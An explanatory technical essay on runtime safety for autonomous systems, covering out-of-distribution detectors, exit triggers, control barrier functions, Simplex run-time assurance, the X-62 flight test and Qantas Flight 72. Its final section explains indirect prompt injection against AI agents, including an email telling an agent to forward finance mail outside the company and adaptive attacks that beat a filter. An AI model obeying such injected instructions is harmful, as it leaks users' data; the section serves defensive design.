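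Detection becomes possible if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance *τ* from every familiar one. The detector can then accept only inputs within *τ* of a training example. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and it will reject fewer familiar ones as the number of examples grows. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, a developer can know in advance how many examples are enough.

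A detector can need an enormous number of examples. Suppose each measurement runs from 0 to 1 and the detector needs roughly one example for every tenth of the range. One measurement then requires 10 examples, six require a million, and a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels requires 10⁷⁸⁴. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang and Li, 2024) proves several impossibility theorems but notes that the conditions of some may not hold in practice. A developer who knows how unfamiliar inputs will differ from familiar ones can therefore still build a useful detector.

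Detectors that read a trained model's internal values can miss unfamiliar inputs because the model may learn only the features its training task requires. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a detector could recognise dogs as unfamiliar. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The detector scored 0.537 because training had not required the network to learn how dogs differ from cats.

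Confidence scores fail because they measure how sure a model is about which of its classes to choose, not whether any of them applies. Li, Lu and colleagues set several confidence-based detectors to accept 95 per cent of familiar images. Across 14 image models, these detectors also accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images on average.

The usual remedies help less than one might hope:

- *Larger models trained on more data* do learn more features, but slowly. On a difficult test, the internal values of the largest model still mixed up some familiar and unfamiliar images in a way that no detector reading them could undo.
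- *Ensembles* treat disagreement between several models as a warning. With more training data the models agree more, including on inputs they have never seen.
- *An extra class for "anything else"* works only for things like the examples in it. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but often failed on hamsters and mice.
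- *Training a model to be unsure about strange images* improved detection on most tests, but it also reduced the model's accuracy by more than 10 per cent on altered images that it should have recognised.

Published scores can also be too optimistic because researchers often fit part of a detector to one set of unfamiliar images and then test it on other images from the same set. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, tested such detectors on sets not used for fitting. With a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, one fitted detector scored 94.5 (AUROC × 100) under the usual test and 74.7 on new sets. A method that used no unfamiliar images scored 80.8. With a larger collection, the fitted detector kept only about a quarter of its apparent advantage. Lee and Kang found one safe practice, tuning a single constant on a separate validation set.

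Flawed tests can also make detectors look weaker than they are. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines a benchmark that counted a class from the training data as unfamiliar. Correcting the mistake raised a detector's AUROC from 0.326, which is worse than chance, to 0.911.

When a detector fails, a developer needs to know whether a better one could succeed. *MOOD* (2026) compares 15 detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. In some tasks, the model's internal values contained a clear sign that an input was unfamiliar, but the detectors could not extract it, so a better detector could help. In others, the internal values contained no such sign, and the developer would have to change the model or measure something else.

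*AP-OOD* (2026) points out that it is hard to define which inputs are familiar, or in-distribution, for large language models, because their training data are broad and often secret and they are trained in several phases. It also warns that success on particular datasets may be weak evidence of general ability, because most plausible unfamiliar inputs remain untested.

If a developer can name and measure a dangerous condition, measuring it directly is better than relying on an out-of-distribution monitor to flag the resulting images as unusual. A rain gauge, for example, can be wrong, but engineers can test how often it is. The monitor is most useful as an additional check for conditions that nobody listed.

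### The trigger rule

Even a perfect monitor can act too late. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes that a vehicle which starts its transition at the border of its ODD leaves the ODD during the transition. The European Commission's rules for approving driverless vehicles require the system to anticipate exits from the ODD and to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre when it reaches the boundary. A system that met only the second requirement would start the manoeuvre with no margin.

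The margin is sized by the same rule as a reactor's trigger. Let *L* be the limit, *g* the fastest rate at which the hazard can grow, and *T* the time the system needs to reach safety. Ignoring measurement error, the trigger can be no higher than *L − gT*.

Suppose a car must not stand in more than 15 centimetres of water and needs 5 minutes to leave a flooding road. If the water can rise by 1 centimetre a minute, the trigger, which is the depth at which the car must start leaving, is 15 − (5 × 1) = 10 centimetres. If the water can rise by 4 centimetres a minute, the trigger would be 15 − (5 × 4) = −5 centimetres. No usable trigger exists in that case, because even a car that starts leaving while the road is dry may be too late.

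This gives an exact meaning to the word "volatile". If *h₀* is the ordinary level of the hazard, a condition is volatile for a system when

*gT ≥ L − h₀*

In the example, the ordinary level is a dry road, so flooding is volatile if the water can rise by 3 centimetres a minute or more. Whether flooding is volatile depends on the system as well as the weather. If the car could leave in 3 minutes, water rising by 4 centimetres a minute would not be volatile, and the trigger would be at a depth of 3 centimetres.

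Measuring the hazard itself is not enough when conditions can change quickly. The operator has to either use an earlier signal, such as a rainfall forecast, or shorten the time the system needs to exit, or keep the system away altogether. Forecasts and official alerts can also come too late, as they did in Atlanta.

The same rule works in reverse for quantities that fall, such as visibility. Under the European Commission's rules, a car performing a minimal risk manoeuvre should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car travelling at 25 metres per second takes 6.25 seconds to stop. If visibility can fall by 20 metres every second as the car enters a fog bank, it can fall by 125 metres in that time. To stop before visibility drops below 60 metres, the car has to start braking when visibility is 185 metres.

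The time *T* includes the time the monitor takes to decide, so waiting for more readings to rule out false alarms means the trigger must be set earlier. Suppose a water sensor takes one reading a minute and one reading in ten is a false alarm. If the car waits for three alarms in a row, about one set of three readings in 1,000 will be false, provided the errors are independent. But waiting adds two minutes to the exit, and with water rising by 1 centimetre a minute, the trigger has to move from 10 centimetres to 8. The car then turns back from puddles it could have driven through, which loses some of the availability gained from fewer false alarms.

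The fastest rate *g* is usually the hardest number to find. A developer might set it to the fastest rise in 99 recorded storms. If the rise in the next storm comes from the same distribution as those 99, the chance that it sets a new record is at most 1 in 100. A blocked drain or a change in climate would break that assumption, and the trigger would then come too late more often than the developer planned.

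A safe exit depends on more than a well-placed trigger. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) divides the safety argument for leaving an operational design domain into three claims: the system measures the conditions correctly, recognises that they put it outside the domain, and carries out the manoeuvre. A car can measure the rain perfectly and still fail to recognise that it must stop immediately. If each step works 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about 3 exits in 100 will fail. The paper suggests tracking how often a triggered manoeuvre ends in a minimal risk condition, and improving the manoeuvre if that rate falls below a set level. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the outcome after a fault depends on both when the manoeuvre starts and how the vehicle stops.

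## How a safe envelope is defined and enforced

A monitor may correctly detect that a car has entered fog. Engineers still have to define a safe envelope by working out how fast the car can safely drive there, and enforce it by holding the car to that limit whatever its driving model commands.

### A speed limit derived from braking

The braking rule from the ODD example applies here too. A car's stopping distance must not exceed the distance *R* at which it can detect an obstacle:

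*vt + v²/(2a) ≤ R*

Solving for the speed *v* gives the highest safe speed for a braking delay *t* and a deceleration *a*:

*v = √(a²t² + 2aR) − at*

If fog limits the view to 30 metres and the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second, it may drive at up to 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour). On a wet road where the brakes achieve only 3 metres per second squared, it may drive at up to 12 metres per second.

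These limits are calculated for a stationary obstacle. If another car may approach in the same lane at the same speed, and both brake equally hard, each must stop within half of the 30 metres. The limit at the higher deceleration then falls from 15 to 10 metres per second.

The guarantee also depends on the estimate of *R*. If the software estimates that the car can see 40 metres when it can really see 30, the formula allows 17.7 metres per second. At that speed the car needs 40 metres to stop, so it hits an obstacle that appears at 30 metres with 10 metres of braking still to do. Its speed on impact is √(2 × 5 × 10), or 10 metres per second. An overestimate of 1 metre can cause an impact at 3.2 metres per second. In both cases the car has obeyed its speed limit, so a log of its speed would show no violation.

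### Invariant sets and Nagumo's theorem

The car must also stay safe at every later moment. Engineers can prove this by showing that its safe envelope is an invariant set, which the car never leaves once inside. They usually describe such a set with a function *h* of the state *x*. The set contains all states where *h(x)* ≥ 0, and its boundary consists of those where *h(x)* = 0.

In the 1940s, the mathematician Mitio Nagumo found a test for invariance that looks only at the boundary. Konda, Ames and Coogan (2019), in *Characterizing Safety*, give a version with three conditions:

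- Each starting state leads to only one possible future.
- *h* is continuously differentiable, meaning that it has no jumps or sharp corners.
- The gradient of *h*, the list of rates at which *h* changes with each part of the state, is not zero anywhere on the boundary.

Under these conditions, the set is invariant if and only if

*dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0*

The inequality is necessary because a system that starts at a boundary point where *h* is falling has a negative *h* a moment later, which puts it outside the set.

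The inequality is also sufficient, though this is harder to show. A system can leave the set only by crossing the boundary, which is impossible if *h* is rising everywhere along it. The difficult case is *dh/dt* = 0, where the system may be sliding along the boundary. A tiny extra push in the direction of the gradient, in which *h* rises fastest, would make *dh/dt* positive because the gradient is not zero, so the pushed system could not leave. As the push shrinks to zero, the pushed system's path approaches the real system's path, because the real system has only one possible path from its starting point. A limit of paths inside the set lies inside it or on its boundary, so the real system stays in the set too.

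The braking car gives a simple check. Let *d* be the distance to the obstacle, leave out the delay, and define

*h = d − v²/(2a)*

This is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. Its rate of change with *d* is always 1, so the gradient is never zero. Under full braking, *d* falls at the rate *v* and *v* falls at the rate *a*, so

*dh/dt = −v + (v/a) × a = 0*

Under full braking, the margin *h*, which is the distance to the obstacle minus the distance the car needs to stop, stays constant. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second, 50 metres from an obstacle and braking fully at 5 metres per second squared, needs 40 metres to stop, so its margin is 10 metres. Two seconds later it is travelling at 10 metres per second with 20 metres left. The margin is still 10 metres, and the car stops that far from the obstacle. If it brakes at half strength instead, *h* falls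 at the rate *v*/2, where *v* is the car's speed. A moving car on the boundary of the safe envelope, where *h* is zero, therefore has to brake fully to stay inside.

Konda and colleagues also give an example that shows why the gradient condition matters. Let the state be a single number *x* that falls steadily, so that *dx/dt* = −1, and let *h* = *x*³. The safe set is every *x* of zero or more. At the boundary,

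*dh/dt = 3x² × (−1) = 0*

The inequality holds, yet *x* passes through zero and leaves the set. The test fails because the gradient, 3*x*², is zero at the boundary. Describing the same set with *h* = *x* gives *dh/dt* = −1, which shows that the set is not invariant. An engineer who checked only the inequality could therefore certify an unsafe system because of the formula chosen for *h*.

### Control barrier functions

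Nagumo's theorem applies to a system whose controller is already fixed. A learned driving model may command almost anything, so engineers need to know which commands are safe in each state. If they leave the model unrestricted until *h* reaches zero and only then require *dh/dt* ≥ 0, the car might switch from full acceleration to full braking in an instant, and small measurement errors could trigger the switch too early or too late.

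Control barrier functions make the restriction gradual. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define *h* as one if every state has an available command that satisfies

*dh/dt ≥ −α(h)*

where *α* is an increasing function that equals zero at zero. A simple choice is *α(h)* = *kh* for some positive number *k*. Far inside the set, *h* may then fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all, which is Nagumo's inequality. Outside the set *h* has to rise, so a system that has somehow left moves back towards it.

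Some earlier methods required *dh/dt* ≥ 0 everywhere. That rule is too strict, because a car with a margin of 100 metres could never let it shrink. Ames and colleagues show that the newer condition is sufficient for safety if the gradient condition holds and the controller has no abrupt jumps. For closed and bounded sets it is also necessary, meaning that *h* satisfies it whenever any such controller can keep the system inside the set.

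A safety filter uses this inequality to correct a model's commands. At each moment, it looks for the command *u* that satisfies the inequality and is closest to the model's command, measured by squared difference. If the model's command already satisfies the inequality, the filter passes it on unchanged.

Consider a car that must stay at least two seconds behind the vehicle ahead. Ames and colleagues use the barrier

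*h = D − τv*

where *D* is the gap, *τ* the minimum time and *v* the car's speed. If the vehicle ahead travels at a steady speed *w* and *u* is the car's acceleration, then *dh/dt* = *w* − *v* − *τu*. With *α(h)* = *kh*, the inequality becomes

*u ≤ (w − v + kh)/τ*

The table shows the result for a car at 25 metres per second behind a lorry at 20, with *τ* = 2 seconds and *k* = 0.5 per second. The driving model commands an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared each time.

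| Gap (m) | *h* (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) | Command after the filter (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 56 | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| 50 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

If the model had commanded braking at 2 metres per second squared with a gap of 56 metres, the filter would not have changed anything.

*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2015) describes how an adaptive cruise control can combine such a barrier with the driver's chosen speed. The following distance is a constraint the system must satisfy, even if the car has to miss its target speed to do so. When the lorry leaves the lane, the car accelerates back to the chosen speed.

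The same barrier fails if the vehicle ahead is stationary. With a gap of 50 metres and a speed of 25 metres per second, the formula requires braking at 12.5 metres per second squared. If the tyres allow only 7, no available command satisfies the inequality. The two-second rule is a reasonable limit, but it does not define an invariant set for a car with limited braking.

### The largest safe set and smaller ones

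Engineers have to distinguish states that are within the system's limits now from states in which the system can stay within them. The largest safe set contains every state from which at least one sequence of available commands keeps the system within its limits forever. Staying in this set is necessary for safety, because from any state outside it, every sequence of commands eventually breaks a limit.

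The largest set is easy to find for a car that can only brake in a straight line, because it is just the states where *d* − *v*²/(2*a*) is zero or more. For most systems it is much harder to find. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers generally have to solve a partial differential equation over the whole space of states, and that the work grows steeply with the number of variables. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 points for the car's distance and speed, but 10¹⁶ for a simple aircraft model with eight variables.

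A method that needs less computation is to simulate one backup manoeuvre, such as hard braking, from the current state. If the manoeuvre breaks no limit and ends somewhere the system can remain safe, such as at a standstill off the road, the current state belongs to the safe set. The set is invariant under the manoeuvre because the rest of the manoeuvre still works from each later state along the path.

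This set is sufficient for safety, but it may be much smaller than the largest safe set. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from a stationary obstacle, needs 40 metres to stop if its brakes achieve 5 metres per second squared, so a set based on braking excludes this state. But if the next lane is empty and the car can accelerate sideways at 4 metres per second squared, it can move 3 metres to the side in about 1.2 seconds. It travels about 24 metres forward in that time, so it can get past the obstacle. Excluding the state reduces availability, since a filter would have slowed the car earlier than necessary.

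Engineers can recover some of these states by adding manoeuvres. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a mobile robot that switched between several verified controllers according to the situation. This gave the robot's unverified controller, a model trained to imitate demonstrations, more room to operate. The robot stayed safe even when the researchers injected faults.

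### Run-time assurance and the Simplex architecture

Engineers can also design a system to switch to another controller when the first approaches a limit, instead of filtering its commands. This is called the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to work by Sha in 2001. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while it ran. Aerospace engineers call the general approach run-time assurance, and ASTM International's standard practice F3269 covers it for aircraft.

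A Simplex system has an untrusted controller that normally operates it, a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified, a monitor that predicts whether the next command is safe, and a switch that selects which controller acts. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) sets out one version of the procedure:

1. Take the untrusted controller's command and calculate the state it would lead to.
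2. From that state, simulate the backup controller for a fixed number of steps.
3. If the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a set that the backup can keep invariant, carry out the command.
4. Otherwise, carry out the backup's command.

The system must start in a state from which the backup works. After that, the backup can always be used, because the switch accepts a command only after the monitor confirms that the backup will work from the resulting state. If the switch rejects a command, the system remains in a state from which the previous check confirmed that the backup works.

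Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 43 metres from an obstacle, and its brakes act instantly and slow it at 5 metres per second squared. The untrusted controller commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks every tenth of a second. After one step, the car would be travelling at 20.2 metres per second with 40.99 metres left. It would need 40.80 metres to stop, so the switch accepts the command. After a second step of acceleration, the car would have 38.96 metres left but need 41.62 to stop, so the switch rejects the command and brakes. The car stops 19 centimetres from the obstacle.

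This is close enough that an error in the simulation could lead to a collision. If the real brakes took half a second to act, the car would travel another 10 metres first and hit the obstacle. The monitor therefore has to simulate the brakes accurately, including the delay. Some monitors allow for uncertainty by calculating a region that contains every state the system could reach, instead of a single path. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes ways to do this quickly enough to use during operation.

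The same paper stresses that the backup does not have to do the untrusted controller's job. A driving model has to read signs and handle junctions, while its backup may only have to bring the car to a safe stop. This makes the backup simple enough to verify, although somebody still has to establish that the stop is safe.

Engineers must also decide when the untrusted controller may take over again. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows this once the system is safe and stable. If the thresholds for taking control away and returning it were the same, the system could switch back and forth many times a second. One remedy is to require a larger margin for the return. The car might brake when its margin reaches zero and give control back only when the margin exceeds 10 metres.

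Simplex greatly reduces what engineers need to verify, because they can leave the learned controller unverified and concentrate on the monitor, the switch, the backup and the model of the vehicle's motion. They also have to check that a single fault cannot disable both controllers. Running several identical copies of a program protects against a broken computer but not against a design error, which every copy shares. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor. It also applies the architecture to perception as well as control, since a verified backup cannot brake for an obstacle that no sensor or perception program has reported.

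### A flight test on a fighter jet

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested a run-time assurance system called Guardrails with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. They installed it on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet that an AI system can also fly. A human pilot flew the aircraft in these tests and tried to break the limits.

Guardrails used a level 180-degree turn as its backup manoeuvre. It repeatedly simulated the turn from the aircraft's current state and took the smallest safety margin along the path as *h*. It then blended the pilot's command with the backup's:

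*command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command*

Inside the safe set, the weight *λ* is *e*^(−*βh*), where *β* is a positive constant. It is close to 0 far from the limits and reaches 1 at the boundary. Suppose the pilot commands a roll of 30 degrees per second towards a forbidden area and the backup commands 10 degrees per second the other way. At a *λ* of 0.75, the weighted commands cancel out and the aircraft stops rolling.

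Near the boundary, blending can alter commands that were already safe, so it does not make the smallest possible change. But it is faster than a filter that finds the smallest change, because that filter needs the gradient of *h*, which takes a lot of computation when *h* comes from simulating eight variables.

The researchers set three kinds of limit, sometimes all at once:

| Quantity | Limit | Result |
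|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Kept |
| Position | One side of a virtual fence | Kept |
| Load on the aircraft and pilot | 0.2 to 4 g | Exceeded briefly by fractions of a g |

In one test, Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75 degrees to turn it along the fence while the pilot tried to bank towards it. A level turn at that angle produces about 3.9 g, just under the limit. In another test, the pilot repeatedly tried to breach the fence, the altitude floor and the load limits over ten minutes. The aircraft never crossed the fence or the floor.

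The load limit was slightly less successful because the model was inaccurate. Guardrails capped the commanded load at 4 g and treated the aircraft's response as a simple lag that never overshoots. The real aircraft sometimes overshot by a small amount, so an exact limit on the command did not exactly limit the load on the aircraft. Singletary and colleagues suggest leaving a margin below the limit or using a more accurate model.

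A pilot would also notice some effects of Guardrails. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. The system began to intervene quite far above the floor, which took away some freedom unnecessarily. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. Guardrails did not control speed, so an aircraft could stay within every limit and still become dangerously slow. The researchers propose adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wings meet the air.

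The aircraft completed all 14 planned tests over five flights, but that is too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if the tests were independent and representative, 14 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The argument for safety therefore has to rest mostly on the mathematics, which covers any commands from a human or an AI pilot as long as the model of the aircraft is accurate. The tests are better evidence that this simplified model, which leaves out wind, was accurate enough for these manoeuvres.

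### When the measurements are wrong

The proofs so far assume that the controller knows the true state. If its estimate has a bounded error, engineers can restore the guarantee for a simple envelope by assuming the worst case. For example, if the car's estimate of visibility in fog may be up to 10 metres too high, the formula uses 20 metres when the estimate is 30, and the speed limit falls from 15 to 11.9 metres per second.

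In more complicated systems, a small error can have a surprisingly large effect. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, give the example of a state *x* that must not exceed 2 and changes according to

*dx/dt = −x + x²u*

If the command *u* is zero, *x* shrinks towards zero and the system is safe. If a fault adds 1 to the command, the rate of change at *x* = 2 is −2 + 4 = 2, so *x* leaves the safe set and grows without limit. The controller *u* = −*x*² is more robust. It keeps *x* from exceeding 2 + *δ*²/4 under any disturbance of up to *δ*, which is a limit of 2.25 for a disturbance of 1.

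A measurement error has much the same effect as a disturbance, because the controller calculates a suitable command for the wrong state. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, use this fact to extend barrier functions to measurement errors. They add a safety margin to the usual inequality:

*dh/dt ≥ −α(h) + γ₁s + γ₂s²*

Here *s* measures how strongly the command affects *h*, and *γ₁* and *γ₂* are positive numbers the engineer chooses. The margin is largest where a wrong command would do the most harm.

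Their guarantee requires that the measurement error never exceeds some bound *δ*, that the controller satisfies the stronger inequality in every state, and that its command changes continuously with the measured state. The safe set must also lie within a bounded region. The result then depends on the size of *δ*:

- Below a first threshold, the system stays in the original safe set.
- Between that threshold and a higher one, it stays in a somewhat larger set.
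- Above the higher threshold, there is no guarantee.

The larger set is useful only if staying inside it still prevents harm. A car can safely overshoot its limit by a metre if that limit is 5 metres from a wall, but not if the limit is the wall itself. Engineers can build the controller without knowing *δ*, but they need to know *δ* to tell which guarantee applies.

Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a robot in a corridor that extended one unit to either side of its centre line. They told the robot to follow a path that swung two units to either side, and corrupted its measurements so that it seemed further from the walls than it was. With an ordinary barrier function, the robot left the corridor at an error as small as 0.1. With the stronger inequality, it stayed inside until the error reached a threshold that depended on *γ₁* and *γ₂*.

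When both numbers were 2 and the error was 0.1, the protection kept the robot near the middle of the corridor, and it barely followed its path. Raising the numbers further does not always help, because the controller may begin to react sharply to tiny changes in its measurements. If commands can be as large as necessary, every ordinary barrier function also works with the stronger inequality, but real brakes and motors may be too weak to satisfy it.

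An older method, the measurement-robust barrier function, requires engineers to know the maximum error in advance. It keeps the system in the original safe set if the error stays within that bound, but guarantees nothing if the error exceeds it. In one simulation that began just outside the safe set, large errors made the state grow without limit under the older method, while the newer method kept it bounded.

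All these methods assume that errors stay reasonably small. Developers can often justify that assumption for a working sensor, whose errors they can measure, but a broken sensor may report almost any value. The errors of a learned perception system are even harder to bound, because its monitors miss some of them.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, false sensor data caused the flight-control software on Qantas Flight 72 to push the aircraft's nose down when nothing was wrong with its flight path. The Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated for three years.

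An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air. If it is too high, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. To keep the aircraft within its safe envelope, the A330's flight-control computers could command the nose down when they detected too high an angle. They received the angle from three separate units. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains that they normally checked the three values against each other and used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed greatly from the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds.

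Replacing a brief spike with a remembered value worked well for a single false reading. But if the same unit produced a second brief spike that was present 1.2 seconds after the first, that spike could get through when the remembered value expired.

At 12:40 local time, one unit began to send wrong data, while the other two worked normally throughout. The ATSB found that the unit's angle of attack reading went from 2.1 degrees to 50.6 and back to 2.1 in three successive one-second samples. The unit marked these values as valid. The autopilot disconnected, and over the next two minutes the crew received repeated warnings that the aircraft was stalling and others that it was flying too fast.

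Two minutes after the fault began, the computers commanded a sharp nose-down movement. The aircraft pitched to 8.4 degrees below the horizontal and lost 650 feet. Vertical acceleration reached −0.8 g, which threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. The captain pulled back on his sidestick within about a second, but the control surfaces took another second or two to respond. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

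Two protective functions produced the pitch-down. An extract from the ATSB's interim findings, which a contributor posted in the discussion *AF447* on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, attributes 4 degrees of the 10-degree command to the angle-of-attack protection and the other 6 to a function that counteracts unwanted nose-up movements. Both responded to the same false data, so having two functions made the error worse.

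The measured angle was wrong by more than 48 degrees, so no barrier method designed for small errors would have helped. The computers needed to detect that the unit had failed, and they had two correct readings they could have used to do so. Their designers had not fully considered repeated spikes from one unit, and none of the reviews, simulations and tests in the early 1990s exposed this gap.

The ATSB knew of no other case of this failure in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft, and considered this frequency acceptable under the certification rules for an event of that severity. Ordinary testing would have been very unlikely to find the failure.

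Airbus's first change, eight days after the accident, was to tell A330 crews how to switch off a unit that showed this kind of fault. Regulators made the procedure mandatory, and Airbus revised it twice after finding further problems, including a similar fault on another Qantas A330 that December.

Airbus also rewrote the software. ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011) reports that the new algorithm no longer holds a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. It checks each unit's readings for consistency and oscillation, and ignores that unit's air data for the rest of the flight if it finds a problem. Qantas had an interim version on all its A330s by November 2009. The manufacturer of the faulty unit agreed to improve the unit's self-tests, although investigators never established what had triggered the fault.

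The new algorithm protects against incorrect data from any one of the three units. If two units failed in the same way at the same time, they could still outvote the correct one.

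## Limits for AI agents that read untrusted content

On Qantas Flight 72, a faulty unit sent false readings and the flight computers acted on them. An AI agent that reads email can fail in a similar way, but someone may have written the false input on purpose. An agent here is a language model (a learned model that reads and writes text) connected to tools that let it open web pages, send messages or run programs.

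In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the attack indirect when the text arrives in outside material such as a web page, an email or a document. The attack works because the model receives the user's request and the outside text as one stream. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of a text but not in another.

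An ODD can include a rainfall limit because a gauge can measure rainfall. A developer can also limit an email's length, language or file type, but an email within those limits can still contain an attack. "Please forward this invoice to the address below" may be a routine request or an attack, depending on who wrote it and what the user wants. Developers cannot test every possible message, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ different sequences of 100 words. They can hardly exclude unfamiliar text, because people use these agents largely to handle messages and pages they haven't read.

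Some developers put a filter in front of the agent, usually another learned model that checks for injected instructions. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested one such filter, PIGuard, with an agent running on DeepSeek-v4-Pro. A fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time without the filter and never with it. But the filter also reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent. Attacks adapted to the filter succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time, more often than the fixed attacks did with no filter.

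Willison considers even 99 per cent detection a failure in security work, because attackers look for the remaining 1 per cent. If a filter misses one attack in 100 and its misses are independent, an attacker who sends 100 different messages has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem on abstention allows for an attacker who chooses the inputs, but it sets no fixed limit on how many unusual inputs the system rejects. An email agent that rejected most unusual messages would be of little use.

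### An ODD for general-purpose AI

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023, published by the security company Trail of Bits) proposed giving general AI systems an operational design domain (ODD). It replaces the roads and weather in a car's ODD with five categories. The right-hand column of the table shows these categories applied to an agent that handles a company's invoices.

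| Category | What it covers | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use | Finance |
| Users and agents | The people who build, use or oversee the system, or whose data it handles | Accountants and suppliers |
| Vector | The part of the system where a hazard can arise | Input data, such as emailed invoices |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as race, age, disability or language | The language a supplier writes in |
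| Assets | What the organisation could lose | Money and bank details |

Assessors record the hazards that each combination of categories could produce and rank them by severity and likelihood. Khlaaf does not offer a method for estimating likelihood, which remains an open problem for learned models.

Khlaaf argues that each deployment of a general-purpose model has its own domain to describe, even though the same model can summarise a novel and book a flight. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design under specific requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. Developers should likewise carry out a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general model.

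This answer works well for the invoice agent but less well for a personal assistant in a web browser, because the browser assistant's user chooses a new purpose with every request. Even the invoice agent's ODD has to include emails from strangers, any of which may contain an injection. Khlaaf's categories help people notice that hazard, but they don't define a measurable range that software can check.

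Narrowing the task still makes attacks less likely to succeed. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tests on an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time when users left the most to the agent's discretion, and 13.9 per cent of the time when they specified the task fully.

### From limits on inputs to limits on actions

Developers can try to limit what an agent does after reading untrusted text, since they cannot limit the text itself. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts the morning's email. One message contains an instruction to forward the finance team's mail to an outside address. If the agent has no permission to send that mail outside the company, the attack fails however persuasive the message is.

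Such limits resemble the safety filters that correct a car's commands, but engineers can calculate where a braking car will stop, and they have no equations for the consequences of an email. They therefore rely mostly on fixed rules:

| Limit | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access to a mailbox | Sending or deleting mail | The agent gives the user a false summary |
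| A spending cap of €500 a day | Losing more than €500 a day | The agent spends €500 on the wrong thing |
| A list of approved recipients | Sending data to anyone else | An approved recipient gets data meant for someone else |
| Blocked categories of website, such as banks | Acting on those sites | The agent meets an injection on a permitted site |
| Confirmation of irreversible steps | Taking such a step without a click from the user | The user clicks without reading |

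A precisely defined limit can still be too coarse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox (a closed environment for running programs) permits outgoing mail, a prompt injection can still make the agent send out private data in a plausible email. A finer limit would check where the data in each message came from and who may read it.

Developers can also divide the work between agents so that the one reading untrusted text cannot send, post or delete anything. In tests reported in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026), this division alone made attacks 323 times less successful. Also requiring the reading agent to pass on its results in a fixed format reduced successful attacks to zero. Even then, 63.7 per cent of the injections left traces in the reading agent's summaries.

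Where the software applies a limit also matters. A browser agent mostly clicks on points of the screen, and a click on the same point may open a menu or delete an account. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system, ceLLMate, that checks the requests the browser sends over the network instead of the clicks. Any change to a user's account requires such a request, so a rule can refer to the change itself. This method is harder to apply to desktop programs, which may alter a file without sending a network request.

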